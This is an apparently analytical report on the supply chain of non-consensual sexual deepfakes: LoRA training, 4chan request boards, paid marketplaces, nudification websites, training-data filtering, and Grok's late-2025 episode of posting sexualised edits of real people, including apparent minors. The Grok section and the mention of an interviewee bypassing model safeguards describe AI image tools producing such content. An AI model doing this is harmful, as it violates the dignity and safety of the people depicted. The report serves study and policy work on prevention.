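The low cost comes from how few numbers a LoRA has to train. One layer in Stable Diffusion 1.5 connects the prompt to the picture through a block of 1,280 by 768 weights, using the dimensions in ferrotorch's *sd-v1-5-unet*. Full fine-tuning would adjust all 983,040 of them. With a LoRA made of two thin blocks, 1,280 by 8 and 8 by 768, the number of trained parameters is

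8 × (1,280 + 768) = 16,384

which is one sixtieth of the original. The width of 8 is only an example, and the count rises in proportion to it.

LoRA's saving in memory matters more than its saving in file size. During training, the software needs the model's weights, and for each weight it adjusts, it typically also stores a gradient, which indicates the direction of the next change, and two running averages of past gradients. At four bytes for each of these four values, full fine-tuning of FLUX.1's 12 billion parameters would take 192 GB before any working memory. A LoRA needs the extra values only for its own small matrices, and the frozen weights can stay at lower precision. As a rule of thumb, Spheron estimates that LoRA training takes about 1.5 times as much memory as running the model, while full fine-tuning takes four times as much.

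Training so few numbers also works well with a small set of photographs. The base model can already generate faces, bodies, clothes and lighting, so the LoRA only has to learn what distinguishes one person from everybody else.

### From two hundred photographs to one

Users can skip the training with newer models. In June 2025 Black Forest Labs released FLUX.1 Kontext, an open-weight editing model with 12 billion parameters. It can keep a character consistent from one scene to the next, according to AlternativeTo's *Black Forest Labs launches FLUX.1 Kontext [dev]*. Black Forest Labs advertises FLUX.2 with the phrase "No need for finetuning", because the model can copy a person's appearance directly from reference pictures. Qwen-Image-2.1 and FLUX 3 Image Klein accept up to ten such pictures, and both are small enough to run on a home computer at reduced precision.

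Illustrators and advertisers want this ability because the subject no longer needs to have many photographs online, which is also why it is dangerous. Most private people had some protection when a model needed 200 pictures, and fewer did when it needed 20. Cui and colleagues write that users without technical expertise can now make a sexual image from a single photograph of the target, which almost any profile page or class picture provides. A likeness model trained on 20 photographs may still be more faithful, because one photograph shows a face from only one angle, but someone who only wants to humiliate a classmate may not need that accuracy.

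Some developers have tried to build protections against this use into the model. For FLUX.2, Black Forest Labs filtered sexual images out of the training data, then trained the model further to resist turning an uploaded picture into NCII or CSAM. Before the release, an outside evaluator tried about 2,800 prompts on FLUX.2 and other open-weight models, and the company reports that FLUX.2 resisted better than the leading alternatives. The test covered text prompts and uploaded pictures, which is how an unskilled user would use the model, but not further training by users. People who find FLUX.2 too restrictive can also choose another model.

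Open-weight video models such as Alibaba's Wan can also turn one photograph into a short clip. Hardware still seems to keep some people from using them. Cui and colleagues report that Wan2.1 requires 24 GB of VRAM, three times their figure for SDXL, and suggest this is one reason images remain more common than videos on the board they studied. Even so, videos made up 34% of the sexual deepfakes they found there.

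## Technical skill on a 4chan board where users request sexual deepfakes

Someone with a graphics card and a photograph still needs to know how to use the software, but people who can't or won't learn can ask a stranger to make the image for them.

### Face-swap tools before 2022

The first makers of sexual deepfakes mostly used face-swap programs, which learn a person's face from many pictures and then put it on a performer in an existing pornographic video. Hobbyists shared the results on Reddit until the site banned their forum in early 2018. A replacement called MrDeepFakes opened eight days later, as Timmerman, Mehta and colleagues (2023) note in *Studying the Online Deepfake Community*, and became the largest site of its kind.

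In *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace*, Han, Li and colleagues (2024) examined the site's public pages in late 2023. They found about 611,000 forum profiles, but only 1,880 users had uploaded the site's 42,986 videos. Lack of skill explains only part of the gap, because many accounts were probably idle and many visitors probably only wanted to watch. Still, 57% of the forum's threads were in the section on tools for making videos. Han and colleagues also read 25 guides and tutorial threads, and found that the main obstacles were finding enough pictures of the target's face, learning the software and getting access to powerful hardware.

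Han and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which non-experts made deepfakes fairly easily, but the results looked poor. Skill mattered mostly for realism, and a deepfake can harm its victim even if nobody believes it is real.

People without the skill could pay someone who had it. The site's marketplace had 830 threads with paid requests. Only 58 posts mentioned a price that a buyer or seller would accept, and these prices averaged $87.50 for a video, ranging from $1 to $1,500.

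Most of the targets were famous women. Actors and musicians have thousands of good pictures online, and the site's rules allowed only celebrities. The site enforced this rule poorly. Of the 1,942 people who appeared most often, 271 (14%) fell far below the site's threshold for fame. They included 38 Guatemalan newscasters with few or no followers on social media. Two users had put these 38 people into more than 300 videos.

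### Forty-one days on 4chan

The 4chan board that Cui and colleagues studied has no rule about celebrities. A user posts an ordinary photograph of someone and asks for a sexual version. Other users, whom the community calls "wizards", make the image or video and post it as a reply. The researchers call the two groups requesters and providers. They collected 3,661 threads from 27 January to 8 March 2026, containing 80,366 posts and 49,874 images and videos.

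Cui and colleagues used a chain of classifiers to find the deepfakes. The first classifier kept only sexually explicit images. A commercial detector then identified 13,539 of these as AI-generated. This detector often misses photographs in which AI has replaced only the clothing, because most of the picture is still authentic. They therefore trained their own classifier for these cases, which found another 2,363. They also checked 200 of the 8,203 videos by hand, found that over 98% were sexual deepfakes, and counted all the videos as such. The total came to 24,105 items.

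The home-made classifier is the least certain step. It made no mistakes in testing, but the test set had only 42 images. Its results made up less than a tenth of the total, so the total would change little even if many of them were wrong.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) also studied the same board in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*. They read the text of 1,000 randomly sampled opening posts from November 2024 to September 2025 and classed 86.1% as requests for synthetic sexual imagery of a real person.

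### Requesters and providers

Cui and colleagues used a language model to pick out the requests, and it was right on 95% of the 200 posts they checked. It found 16,876 requests, or about 410 a day. Face-recognition software then searched each thread for a deepfake of the person in the request and found one for 3,814 of the requests (22.6%).

The true rate could be higher, because the software misses replies in which the face is unclear and anything a provider sends by private message. It could also be lower, because the software counts any deepfake in the thread that shows the same face, even one posted before the request. The undercount is probably larger, since the board had more than six deepfakes for every request with a match. Requesters who get no reply can also post again or try a nudification service, so the skill barrier did not necessarily protect the people in the other 77.4% of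 requests.

Asking for help does not prove that a person needs it. The board is free to use, and during the 41 days its users shared links to two complete tutorials that assume no knowledge of machine learning. Some requesters could presumably have learned the method but did not want to spend the time, and others may have lacked a suitable graphics card. For people who could learn, the skill requirement adds friction, because they have to wait for a provider and may give up if nobody replies.

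The providers are hard to count because 91% of posts on the board are anonymous. Cui and colleagues could follow only users who posted under a name, and found 61 who had posted at least five deepfakes each. These users posted 4,981 items, or 20.66% of the total. The most active posted 780, about 19 a day, and the top ten posted roughly 3,260.

Cui and colleagues' figures do not fully support their conclusion that the community "runs on a small cohort of active producers". Nearly four-fifths of the items came from anonymous users or from named users with fewer than five items each, and this group could include fifty people or several thousand. The named accounts do show how much one provider can produce. A skill barrier that stops 99 people out of 100 does not reduce the number of images by 99% if the remaining person takes requests from the others.

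Active providers also seem to attract requests. Named providers started the five threads with the most requests, and requests on the board peaked when the most active provider opened new threads. Some of those requests might otherwise have gone to other threads, so the pattern doesn't show how much demand the providers created.

Providers also influence who becomes a target. Six of the ten most active providers opened threads with their own conditions for requests. Some turned down celebrities and accepted only private individuals. Others asked for the woman's name and her relationship to the requester, which connects the fake to a real identity and makes it more useful for harassment.

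Seventeen of the 61 named providers gave other users practical advice, including on hardware and training LoRAs, which makes the supply of deepfakes less dependent on any one provider. Some providers work for recognition, while others use their free work to advertise paid commissions on private channels.

Closing one source of deepfakes may also send people to another. MrDeepFakes shut down in May 2025, after a service provider cut it off. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro estimated how busy the 4chan board would have been without these events, using a mix of other adult boards on 4chan that matched its earlier activity. The board received about 3,300 more posts a week than estimated. This is weak evidence because only nine other boards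 were suitable for comparison, and 4chan had been offline for eleven days in April. Activity also rose on two other sites, although on one the rise began before the House vote.

### Who the targets are

Non-celebrities made up 55.78% of the targets in the finished items and 74.75% of those in the requests. Cui and colleagues defined celebrities broadly, including influencers with more than 10,000 followers on one platform.

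A system based on Google's Gemini models identified the celebrities, and it was right for 88 of 100 test images. It was instructed to name a celebrity only when very confident, so it probably mistook some minor celebrities for private people. If every error went in that direction, non-celebrities could make up as little as 44% of the finished images, but still about 63% of the requests. It is therefore fairly safe to say that most requests concern people who are not famous, but this is less certain for the finished images.

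The contrast with earlier years is also less dramatic than the paper suggests. Cui and colleagues compare their 55.8% with "only 4.7% in prior studies", but the 4.7% appears to be the remainder after subtracting the 95.3% of targets who were women. Han and colleagues' figure for people who were not really celebrities was 14%. MrDeepFakes also prohibited deepfakes of private people, while the 4chan board allows them, so part of the difference comes from the choice of website. A 41-day study can't show a trend on its own. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro had already found that most requests in their 2024–25 sample seemed to concern private individuals, whom requesters often described as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates.

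Nevertheless, Cui and colleagues plausibly attribute the change to users now needing only one photograph of the target. Non-celebrities made up a larger share of targets in videos, which users typically make from a single photograph, than in images (60.26% versus 53.47%).

Deepfakes of private people are also harder for outsiders to notice. The study counted 2,700 celebrities, and the 50 most frequent accounted for 38% of all celebrity items. Deepfakes of one celebrity appeared in 38 threads, while those of private people rarely appeared outside the thread where they were requested, so many of these people may never find out.

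### Which models the images came from

The commercial detector also estimates which model made an image or video. It attributed 42.4% of the fully AI-generated images to the Stable Diffusion family, including SDXL, and 15.3% to FLUX. The paper's abstract gives 42.7% for Stable Diffusion. The detector attributed 66.5% of the videos to Alibaba's Wan and 7.3% to Tencent's Hunyuan. All of these are open-weight models.

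These shares exclude the 2,363 photographs in which AI replaced only the clothing, because the detector often misclassifies such images as real. These photographs make up about 15% of the images, and may well have been made with a different mix of tools. Cui and colleagues cite evidence that the detector is good at telling AI images from real ones, but they report no test of how well it identifies the source, which is probably harder because users have fine-tuned Stable Diffusion into thousands of variants.

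Even correctly identifying the model that made an image does not show where the model ran. Board users also shared links to websites that generate images for visitors, and such sites can run Stable Diffusion on their own servers. Some of the images may therefore come from people who needed neither a graphics card nor much skill.

SDXL made 36.4% of the celebrity images but only 18.2% of the others, probably because other users have already trained models of celebrities' likenesses. In threads and tutorials, Cui and colleagues found working links to 4,216 fine-tuned models, of which 1,451 were explicitly sexual. Of the sexual models, 864 were LoRAs that each reproduced one person, nearly always a female celebrity, and together they covered 492 people. Someone who downloads one of these files relies on the skill of whoever trained it. Such models rarely exist for a classmate, so the requester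 has to find a provider or use a tool that needs only one photograph.

### How creators learn

*Unlimited Realm of Exploration and Experimentation* (Mink, Qin and Redmiles, 2026) draws on interviews with 28 people who make sexual content with AI, most of them recruited from an online community that prohibits non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). Sixteen made images with set-ups they had built themselves, for example from Stable Diffusion and LoRAs.

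Only three of the 28 interviewees had formally studied AI, though eleven had coded before and eight worked in the technology industry. Others were artists, writers or sex workers. Many learned from other community members. One had picked up some Python. Another had joined several groups to learn how to train a model of a character, and found the most talented people in the groups devoted to sexual content. A moderator said that some newcomers "know absolutely nothing" and come to learn how to make AI pornography. Anyone willing to spend the time can therefore learn for free, and the same techniques work for pictures of real people.

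Most of the 28 participants said they did not make sexual deepfakes. They described an interest in fictional characters, erotic art, the technical challenge and sexual themes that ordinary pornography did not cover. One participant used AI role-play to explore questions about gender identity. None of these interests or uses requires a real person's likeness.

The interviews probably understate abuse. Members of a community that forbids NCII have good reason not to admit to making it, and some could face prosecution. Three of the 28 interviewees admitted it anyway, although none had mentioned it in the screening survey. One had bypassed image models' safeguards to make sexual pictures of public figures. Another had used nudification apps and trained a LoRA of a celebrity because none existed online. This person withdrew the admission when the interviewer asked about personal limits. The third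 had trained a likeness model of a stranger from a folder of pictures sent by a client, and never asked what the client did with it. These admissions therefore can't be used to estimate how common such abuse is among skilled users.

Two other participants had refused to make NCII for clients. One had received a request for sexual images of the client's own relative. The other had built an image tool and said the feature users requested most was undressing people in uploaded photographs. He refused to add it, and his tool does not accept uploaded photographs.

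Such refusals matter because a person without the skill needs a willing provider. They have less effect on a public board, where any one of many strangers can accept a request the others have ignored. Mink and colleagues think that taking nudification tools offline would do little to stop people who can build their own, and suggest working on the norms of these communities instead. That approach seems more promising for the hobbyists they interviewed than for the 4chan providers, whose community rewards them for making NCII.

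### Paid commissions on Civitai and Fiverr

Civitai let users offer small payments, which it calls bounties, for content they lacked the time or skill to make. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026) collected 4,847 bounties from October 2023 to January 2025 for *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*. About 62% asked for a LoRA, which a buyer can reuse for any number of pictures, and only 30% for finished images.

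Real people were the subject of 323 bounties, 289 of which were about women. Only 24 of the 323 were explicitly sexual. The true number may be higher, because Ghosh and colleagues looked for real people only in the titles and descriptions of sexual bounties, and would have missed anyone identified only in a picture. A harmless-looking bounty can also lead to sexual images, because the resulting likeness model can later be combined with a sexual model.

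Bounties for adult content of all kinds paid $6.00 on average, compared with $5.30 for other bounties. These are minimum figures because some buyers arranged further payments in the comments. The adult-content average is far below the $87.50 that a face-swap video cost on MrDeepFakes, although a custom video and a LoRA are different products. Requesters chose a winner for 84.1% of all bounties, so they could usually find someone to do the work for a few dollars.

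Fiverr, a large freelance marketplace, prohibits sexual content and deepfakes. *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces* (Dawoud, Cuevas and Sundara Raman) nevertheless found 593 listings for sexual AI content there in November 2025, with a typical starting price between $10 and $25. About 75% of the sellers had joined that year, compared with 28% in Fiverr's ordinary AI categories, which suggests that new sellers find the skills fairly easy to acquire. Only 44.5% of the listings had ever made a sale, and the top tenth of sellers took an estimated 61% of the revenue.

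Sellers of sexual content favoured tools they could run themselves. About 24% of their listings named Stable Diffusion, 4% named Midjourney and 0.5% named DALL-E. In Fiverr's category for AI artists, 47% of listings named Midjourney. The closed models' restrictions therefore seem to have some effect on which tools people choose, but the sellers had an open-weight alternative.

It is unclear how many of these sellers make NCII. Dawoud and colleagues report that 82.8% of the listings offered "deepfake-enabling features", but this broad category includes any custom model. More than half of the listings mentioned OnlyFans, a subscription site known for adult content, and many sellers offered to create an invented persona for the customer to market there. Only 1.4% of listings explicitly required photographs of a real person, while 20.7% offered to train a custom model. The researchers read the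 advertisements but did not order anything, so they do not know how many of these sellers would train a model on photographs of someone who had not agreed to it.

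## Nudification websites and Grok, which ask for no skill or hardware

Someone who commissions a sexual deepfake still needs a stranger to make it. Nudification services automate the work. A customer uploads an ordinary photograph to a website, app or chatbot, and the operator's computers return a sexual image within minutes. For about two weeks around New Year 2026, Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, did something similar for free for anyone with an account.

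### Twenty websites in July 2024

For *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (2025), Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues went through 20 nudification websites as a new customer would. They had found 24 sites through campaign groups' lists and web searches, but four had gone offline by the final check in July 2024. They considered it unethical to upload anyone's picture, so the study describes what the sites advertised, not how well it worked.

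Nineteen of the sites specialised in undressing women, and nine offered to place the person in a sexual scene. Only ten said anywhere that the customer needed the consent of the person in the photograph, and none checked that the customer had it.

At the cheapest paid tier, an image cost $0.31 on average and $0.06 on the least expensive site. One site in the sample still sent photographs to human "experts" who used AI tools, and charged $20 an image, about 65 times the automated average.

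The computing probably costs the operators very little. At the $0.67 an hour that Spheron charged for a capable graphics card in 2026, an image that takes a minute costs about one cent. This leaves plenty of money for marketing. Eight of the 20 sites paid affiliates to bring in customers, and the six that disclosed their rates offered 25% to 50% of the revenue. Five sites also sold access to their model for $20 to $299, so that even people who don't know how to run a model could resell the service under their own brand.

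### How much traffic the sites get

Puglielli and Craanen (2025) studied 31 websites for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a counter-extremism organisation, in *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online*. 404 Media's *New Research Shows Deepfake Harassment Tools Spread on Social Media* reported that the sites received a combined 21 million visits a month.

A larger survey, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (August 2026), covers 181 sites that together averaged 40.1 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026. This total presumably counts people more than once if they used several sites.

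The survey concludes that the market appears to have grown since 2023, when the research company Graphika counted 24 million unique visitors to 34 providers in one month. Growth is plausible, but the two totals are weak evidence for it. The average per site fell from about 700,000 visitors to about 220,000, so the survey's higher total may only reflect a wider search for sites.

The ten busiest sites in the 2026 survey received 161 million visits in three months, or about 54 million a month. Indicator (2025), a publication that tracks nudification sites, counted just over 10 million visits to ten leading ones in October 2025. The survey's figure could be higher because it also included face-swap tools and general image and video editors that lacked safeguards, and many of their visitors may have had harmless purposes.

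### Which models the services use

Most nudification services probably run on open-weight models, but nobody seems to have counted. Gibson and colleagues write that "many" of their 20 sites referred to being built on open-source models, but they give no number and could not check the sites' statements. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue writes that such tools are "typically" built on models such as Stable Diffusion or Flux, but it also reports no count or test.

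The indirect evidence that undressing apps run on open-weight models is reasonably good. A company that rents out a closed model can cut off an app at any time, whereas an operator who has downloaded a model's weights doesn't depend on such a company. Hobbyists have also published many versions of open-weight models trained on sexual images. Kamachee and colleagues therefore place undressing apps at the end of the open-weight supply chain.

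However, some services may use other technology. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) notes that an undressing app called DeepNude had over 95,000 active users before Stable Diffusion existed. It also cites Wired reporting that people had used ChatGPT and Gemini, both closed, to edit photographs of women to show them in bikinis. Reselling further complicates any count, because one model may power many sites.

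### Where other companies can stop a service

The operator of a nudification website provides a computer with the model on it, so users don't have to set one up themselves, along with a simple page for uploading a photograph and a way to pay. The operator relies on ordinary technology companies for most of this, and those companies could refuse to serve it.

Many operators have prepared for attempts to cut off their payments. Of the 20 sites Gibson and colleagues studied, 17 accepted cryptocurrency, and five accepted nothing else. Eight took PayPal and seven took credit cards. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue examined 28 sites more closely and found payment pages that looked like ordinary card checkouts but sent the money through cryptocurrency intermediaries, which makes it harder for card companies to identify the seller. At least four of the 28 accepted Telegram Stars, the messaging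 app's currency, which people can buy through Apple's and Google's app stores. Apple and Google therefore handle some of the money indirectly, although their rules forbid nudification apps.

Hosting is more concentrated. Cloudflare, which speeds up websites and shields them from attacks, served 104 of the 181 sites in the same survey, and the registrar Namecheap registered 65 of the addresses. The survey does not suggest that either company knew what these customers were selling. Either company could disrupt many sites at once by refusing to serve them, but the operators use standard software that they can quickly move to another provider.

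Login providers could take a simpler step and stop offering sign-in on these sites. In 2024, 12 of the 20 sites let customers sign in with a Google account. In late 2025, Indicator found that six of ten leading sites did, the same share. Losing Google sign-in would only modestly inconvenience customers, because they could usually register with an email address instead.

Advertising seems to bring few visitors directly to nudification sites. Indicator found more than 25,000 advertisements for nudification tools on Meta's platforms during 2025. But display advertising accounted for only 2.7% of visits to the ten busiest sites in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's survey, and social media for 3.6%. About half the visits came from people who went straight to the site. Some of them may have first learned of it from an advertisement, so these percentages probably understate advertising's effect.

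Search engines sent 25% of the visits. In the survey's tests, Google, Bing and Yahoo all returned links to nudification apps on the first page of results, while all six chatbots tested refused to list such apps. Search companies could therefore probably do much more to limit access, though regular customers would not need a search engine to find the sites.

App stores are the clearest example of successful removal in 2026. In January, the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, identified 55 apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's store that could undress women in photographs. The stores deleted most of them. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue still found many apps in March, but the same searches returned none in June. Those searches used common terms for nudification, so they would miss a photo editor that has the same capability but a harmless description.

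### How services recover

Pressure on the websites has had less visible effect. Indicator reported that one service that the press has covered heavily received 1.98 million visits at its main address in October 2025, more than twice its monthly average from December 2024 to May 2025. Traffic to the ten leading sites that Indicator tracks rose by 4% in six months.

Operators also prepare for their websites and bots to be removed. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found at least 12 groups of websites that appeared to share an operator, so when one site closes, customers can often use another. On Telegram, the operators of some nudification bots tell users in advance where to go if the platform deletes the bot, and new bots quickly replace the old ones.

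Ding and colleagues list local lawsuits against nudification apps among the existing countermeasures, along with letters from US attorneys general to search engines and payment companies. But a plaintiff has to find the owner, and registration records concealed the owner's identity for 144 of the 181 sites in the 2026 survey. One of the busiest sites had company registrations in both England and Belize, and terms of service governed by Estonian law.

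Ding and colleagues argue that when separate measures target single images, models or apps, new ones keep appearing. They map 11 kinds of technology that nudification services depend on, from training data to payment processors. The map helps find weak points, but it does not show which combination of measures would work.

### Grok in December 2025 and January 2026

Grok's image model, Aurora, is closed, and its operator, xAI, also owned X at the time. A user could reply to someone's photo on X, tag Grok's account and ask for a change, and the account would post the edited picture publicly. Grok typically refused to produce nudity, but it complied with requests to show people in revealing clothes, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*.

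Requests rose in late December and surged on 31 December, when Elon Musk, who controls both companies, shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

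Three groups estimated how many of the images were sexual. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported an analysis by the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh. Conger and colleagues made another estimate for the New York Times. The third came from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that researches online abuse, and The Decoder describes it in detail.

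| Who made the estimate | Period | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oh, in Bloomberg | 24 hours, 5–6 January | Analysis of images posted by Grok's account | About 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December–8 January | Two AI models applied to 525,000 images, with some checked by hand | At least 1.8 million sexualised images of women (41%) |
| CCDH, in The Decoder | 29 December–8 January | AI-assisted analysis of a random sample of 20,000 images | About 3 million sexualised images (65%), including about 23,000 of children |

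The two estimates are fairly close. Averaged over their periods, the New York Times estimate is about 8,300 images an hour and the CCDH estimate about 11,400. The CCDH figure is higher partly because it includes men and children. CCDH also counted anyone in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, so many of the 3 million images were probably much milder than what nudification sites sell. Neither estimate measures how many of the people pictured had consented.

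The figure for children is less certain. It rests on 101 images in the sample, and sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. Judging age from appearance adds more error. The definition also includes swimwear, so the figure doesn't measure how many images would legally be child sexual abuse material.

The other leading websites for such content together averaged 79 similar images an hour, according to TechSpot (2026). That figure presumably covers only publicly posted images, because nudification services deliver theirs privately. Even so, Grok greatly increased the number of such images people encountered in public, and often posted them directly beneath the victim's photograph.

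### What X changed

On 8 January, X first limited Grok's image generation to paying users. Lawmakers and victims called this "insulting" and "not effective", according to *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026). The number of images still fell considerably. On 14 January, X announced that nobody, including subscribers, could use the Grok account to make images of real people in revealing clothing.

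Independent tests found a large but incomplete improvement. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that people in minimal attire appeared in about half of Grok's images in late December and in under 10% on 13 and 14 January. Most or all of that drop came before the second restriction could have had much effect. Later in January, Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account did not respond to most requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

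The restrictions also applied only to X. AI Forensics and Wired could still generate full nudity and sexual acts on Grok's own website and app. As late as 19 January, AI Forensics was finding images that Grok's tools had made of people who appeared to be minors.

By late March, Grok appeared to have stopped fulfilling these requests on X, according to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue. Users still posted more than 33,000 requests to alter women's appearance in February and more than 15,000 in March. Some of these users may have turned to nudification services or to people who make such images on request, but the survey did not track this.

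On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the CCDH sample were still accessible on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Even after X removed a post, the image often remained available at its direct web address.

### Repairing a closed model and recalling an open one

Grok shows that a closed model can have very weak guardrails. The main protections that xAI lacked had existed for years. OpenAI had taken steps to keep DALL-E 2 from generating realistic faces of real people nearly four years earlier. xAI had full control of its model throughout the episode, but X imposed the first limit only after more than a week of mass abuse and a public outcry.

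When the companies acted, though, the change applied to every user of Grok's account on X at once. Nobody could keep using the earlier version, because the weights had never left xAI's servers. The companies could technically have extended the same restrictions to Grok's website and app, but made a business decision not to.

Stability AI had no such control over Stable Diffusion 1.5, and downloaded copies kept working even after Runway took down the model's main page.

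The operator of a nudification service built on an open-weight model has as much control over its server as xAI has over Grok. It could reject photographs of real people, but would lose most of its customers by doing so. If a court or a hosting company closes the site, the operator and any competitor can still use the model, whereas no one else could run Aurora if xAI shut it down.

A closed model can cause at least as much harm as an open-weight one. Grok was free, easy to use and connected to a huge audience, and in a few days it produced sexualised images on a scale that no individual nudification site is known to have matched.

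## Filtering sexual images out of training data in Stable Diffusion 2.0 and Wan

The developer of an open-weight model has to act before release, unlike xAI, which could tighten Grok's rules after the abuse began. Training data is one of the few things the developer fully controls. Stability AI changed how it selected that data between versions of Stable Diffusion, which created an unplanned experiment.

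The 1.x models were trained on web images with little screening for sexual content. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-2 Model Card* lists filters for image size, visual appeal and watermarks, but none for nudity. For version 2.0, released in November 2022, Stability AI removed adult images before training. It did not say how it handled such images for SDXL, released in 2023. Kamachee and colleagues counted the sexual material that users had made with each generation and found very little for version 2. They treat this as evidence that filtering works, although they describe only an association.

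### Scores and thresholds

Nobody can review billions of pictures by hand, so developers use a classifier that gives each picture a score p between 0 (harmless) and 1 (sexual). They choose a threshold t and keep only the pictures with p below t. LAION's *CLIP based NSFW Detector*, which Stability AI used for version 2.0, calculates the score from a picture's CLIP embedding, the same kind of numerical summary that Stable Diffusion's output filter uses.

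A lower threshold makes the filter stricter. *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) reports that LAION recommended a threshold of 0.5. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* gives a threshold of 0.1 and describes it as conservative.

Some harmless pictures score higher than some sexual ones, so any threshold produces errors. Lowering it reduces the number of sexual pictures that get through and increases the number of harmless ones lost. *LAION-5B* (2022) gives error rates for an earlier classifier, which caught 96.45% of sexual pictures and wrongly discarded 7.96% of harmless ones. In an imaginary collection of 100 million pictures, 3% of them sexual, those rates would mean

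sexual pictures missed = 3,000,000 × 0.0355 ≈ 107,000

harmless pictures lost = 97,000,000 × 0.0796 ≈ 7,700,000

Nearly three quarters of the discarded pictures would be harmless, and the model would still be trained on 107,000 sexual ones. The real numbers could differ a good deal, because LAION measured the error rates on a test set with 1,000 pictures from each of five categories, a mix very different from the web's.

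LAION reported that its later detector was 96.1% accurate on 3,000 hand-labelled pictures. Accuracy alone is a poor measure of a filter for rare content, because a classifier that never flagged anything would be 97% accurate on the imaginary collection above. Birhane and colleagues criticise the reliance on this one measure and want dataset compilers to publish the raw scores, so that each developer can choose a threshold. A model that illustrates children's stories needs a stricter threshold than a model for stock photographs. Birhane and colleagues also found inoffensive pictures whose captions described sexual violence against women, which a filter that only examines images cannot catch.

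Dataset compilers now often combine classifiers. *MONET* (2026), which presents a public collection of 118.6 million pictures, ran three and discarded every picture that any of them flagged, removing 1.19 million, or about 1% of the pool. It then inspected the 100 pictures most similar to a few known sexual ones and found nothing else to remove. This is reassuring, but the check would miss sexual pictures that look unlike the known examples.

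### What the strict threshold cost

Stability AI's filter removed much more than pornography. The company's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) says the filter "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset". Version 2.0 was better at buildings and landscapes, but users had to work harder to get a good picture of a person. Stability AI did not explain why the filter gave images of people such high scores, but presumably portraits and beach photographs resemble pornography more than pictures of buildings do.

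Stability AI loosened the filter for version 2.1, released only a few weeks after 2.0. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card* describes the model as version 2.0 trained for another 220,000 steps with a filter threshold of 0.98. At that threshold, the filter removes only pictures that score very close to 1. The company wrote that the new setting still removed adult content, but some sexual pictures probably got through. The two versions therefore learned from quite different data, which counts of their use do not reflect.

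OpenAI had dealt with a similar problem in DALL-E 2 by keeping its filter strict and giving more weight to the kinds of pictures the filter had thinned out. It trained another classifier to estimate whether a picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, and multiplied the picture's influence on training by

weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

If the classifier gives a picture a 0.8 probability of being "unfiltered", its weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the picture counts as though it appeared four times. This weighting reduced the change in how often captions contained "woman" or "man" to about 1% in either direction. It can't restore kinds of pictures that the filter removed entirely.

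According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card*, OpenAI also relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for the most graphic material, which left more training data and reduced the model's bias against generating women. OpenAI could take that risk more easily than Stability AI because it could still check requests and generated images on its own servers.

### Sexual models on Civitai

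Kamachee and colleagues used Civitai's search to count the fine-tuned models and the pictures for each generation of Stable Diffusion. The third row of this table is calculated from the first two.

| | 1.x | 2.x | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually tagged models | 37,075 | 186 | 19,015 |
| Sexual models for each non-sexual one | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Non-sexual models (implied) | about 75,700 | about 930 | about 27,600 |
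| Picture hits for three sexual search terms | over 179,345 | 128 | over 300,000 |

The picture counts for 1.x and SDXL are minimums, because Civitai shows at most 100,000 results per search. SDXL evidently reached that limit for all three terms. The counts may also include some pictures more than once, since one picture can match several terms.

Stable Diffusion 1.x had at least 1,400 times as many sexual picture hits as 2.x, but hardly anyone used 2.x for anything. There were 199 times as many sexual models based on 1.x as on 2.x, and about 81 times as many non-sexual ones, so only a factor of just under 2.5 (199 divided by 81) is specific to sexual content. About a third of the models based on 1.x were sexual, compared with a sixth for 2.x and two fifths for SDXL.

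The effect appears larger for pictures than for models. Relative to the total number of models in each generation, 1.x had at least 14 times as many sexual picture hits as 2.x. This figure is approximate because the number of models is only a rough measure of how much people used each generation, but it suggests that people who used version 2 made fewer sexual pictures with it.

### Other reasons to avoid version 2

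Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* announced a new text encoder along with the filtered data. Prompts that had worked well with version 1 often gave worse results with version 2, and users had to learn new ones. LoRAs for version 1.5 also don't work with version 2, because the new encoder represents each piece of the prompt with a longer list of numbers.

Fortune (2022) reported that version 2.0 made it harder to generate celebrities as well as sexual images. Users also complained that it no longer imitated particular artists. According to The Decoder, Stability AI had not singled out artists' work for removal, so the new text encoder is a more likely cause than the filter. The filter was partly responsible for the model's trouble generating people in general. Its side effects probably led some users who had no interest in sexual images to avoid version 2.

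People also had little reason to switch to version 2. In Podell and colleagues' comparison, users chose version 2.1 about 7% of the time, roughly as often as version 1.5.

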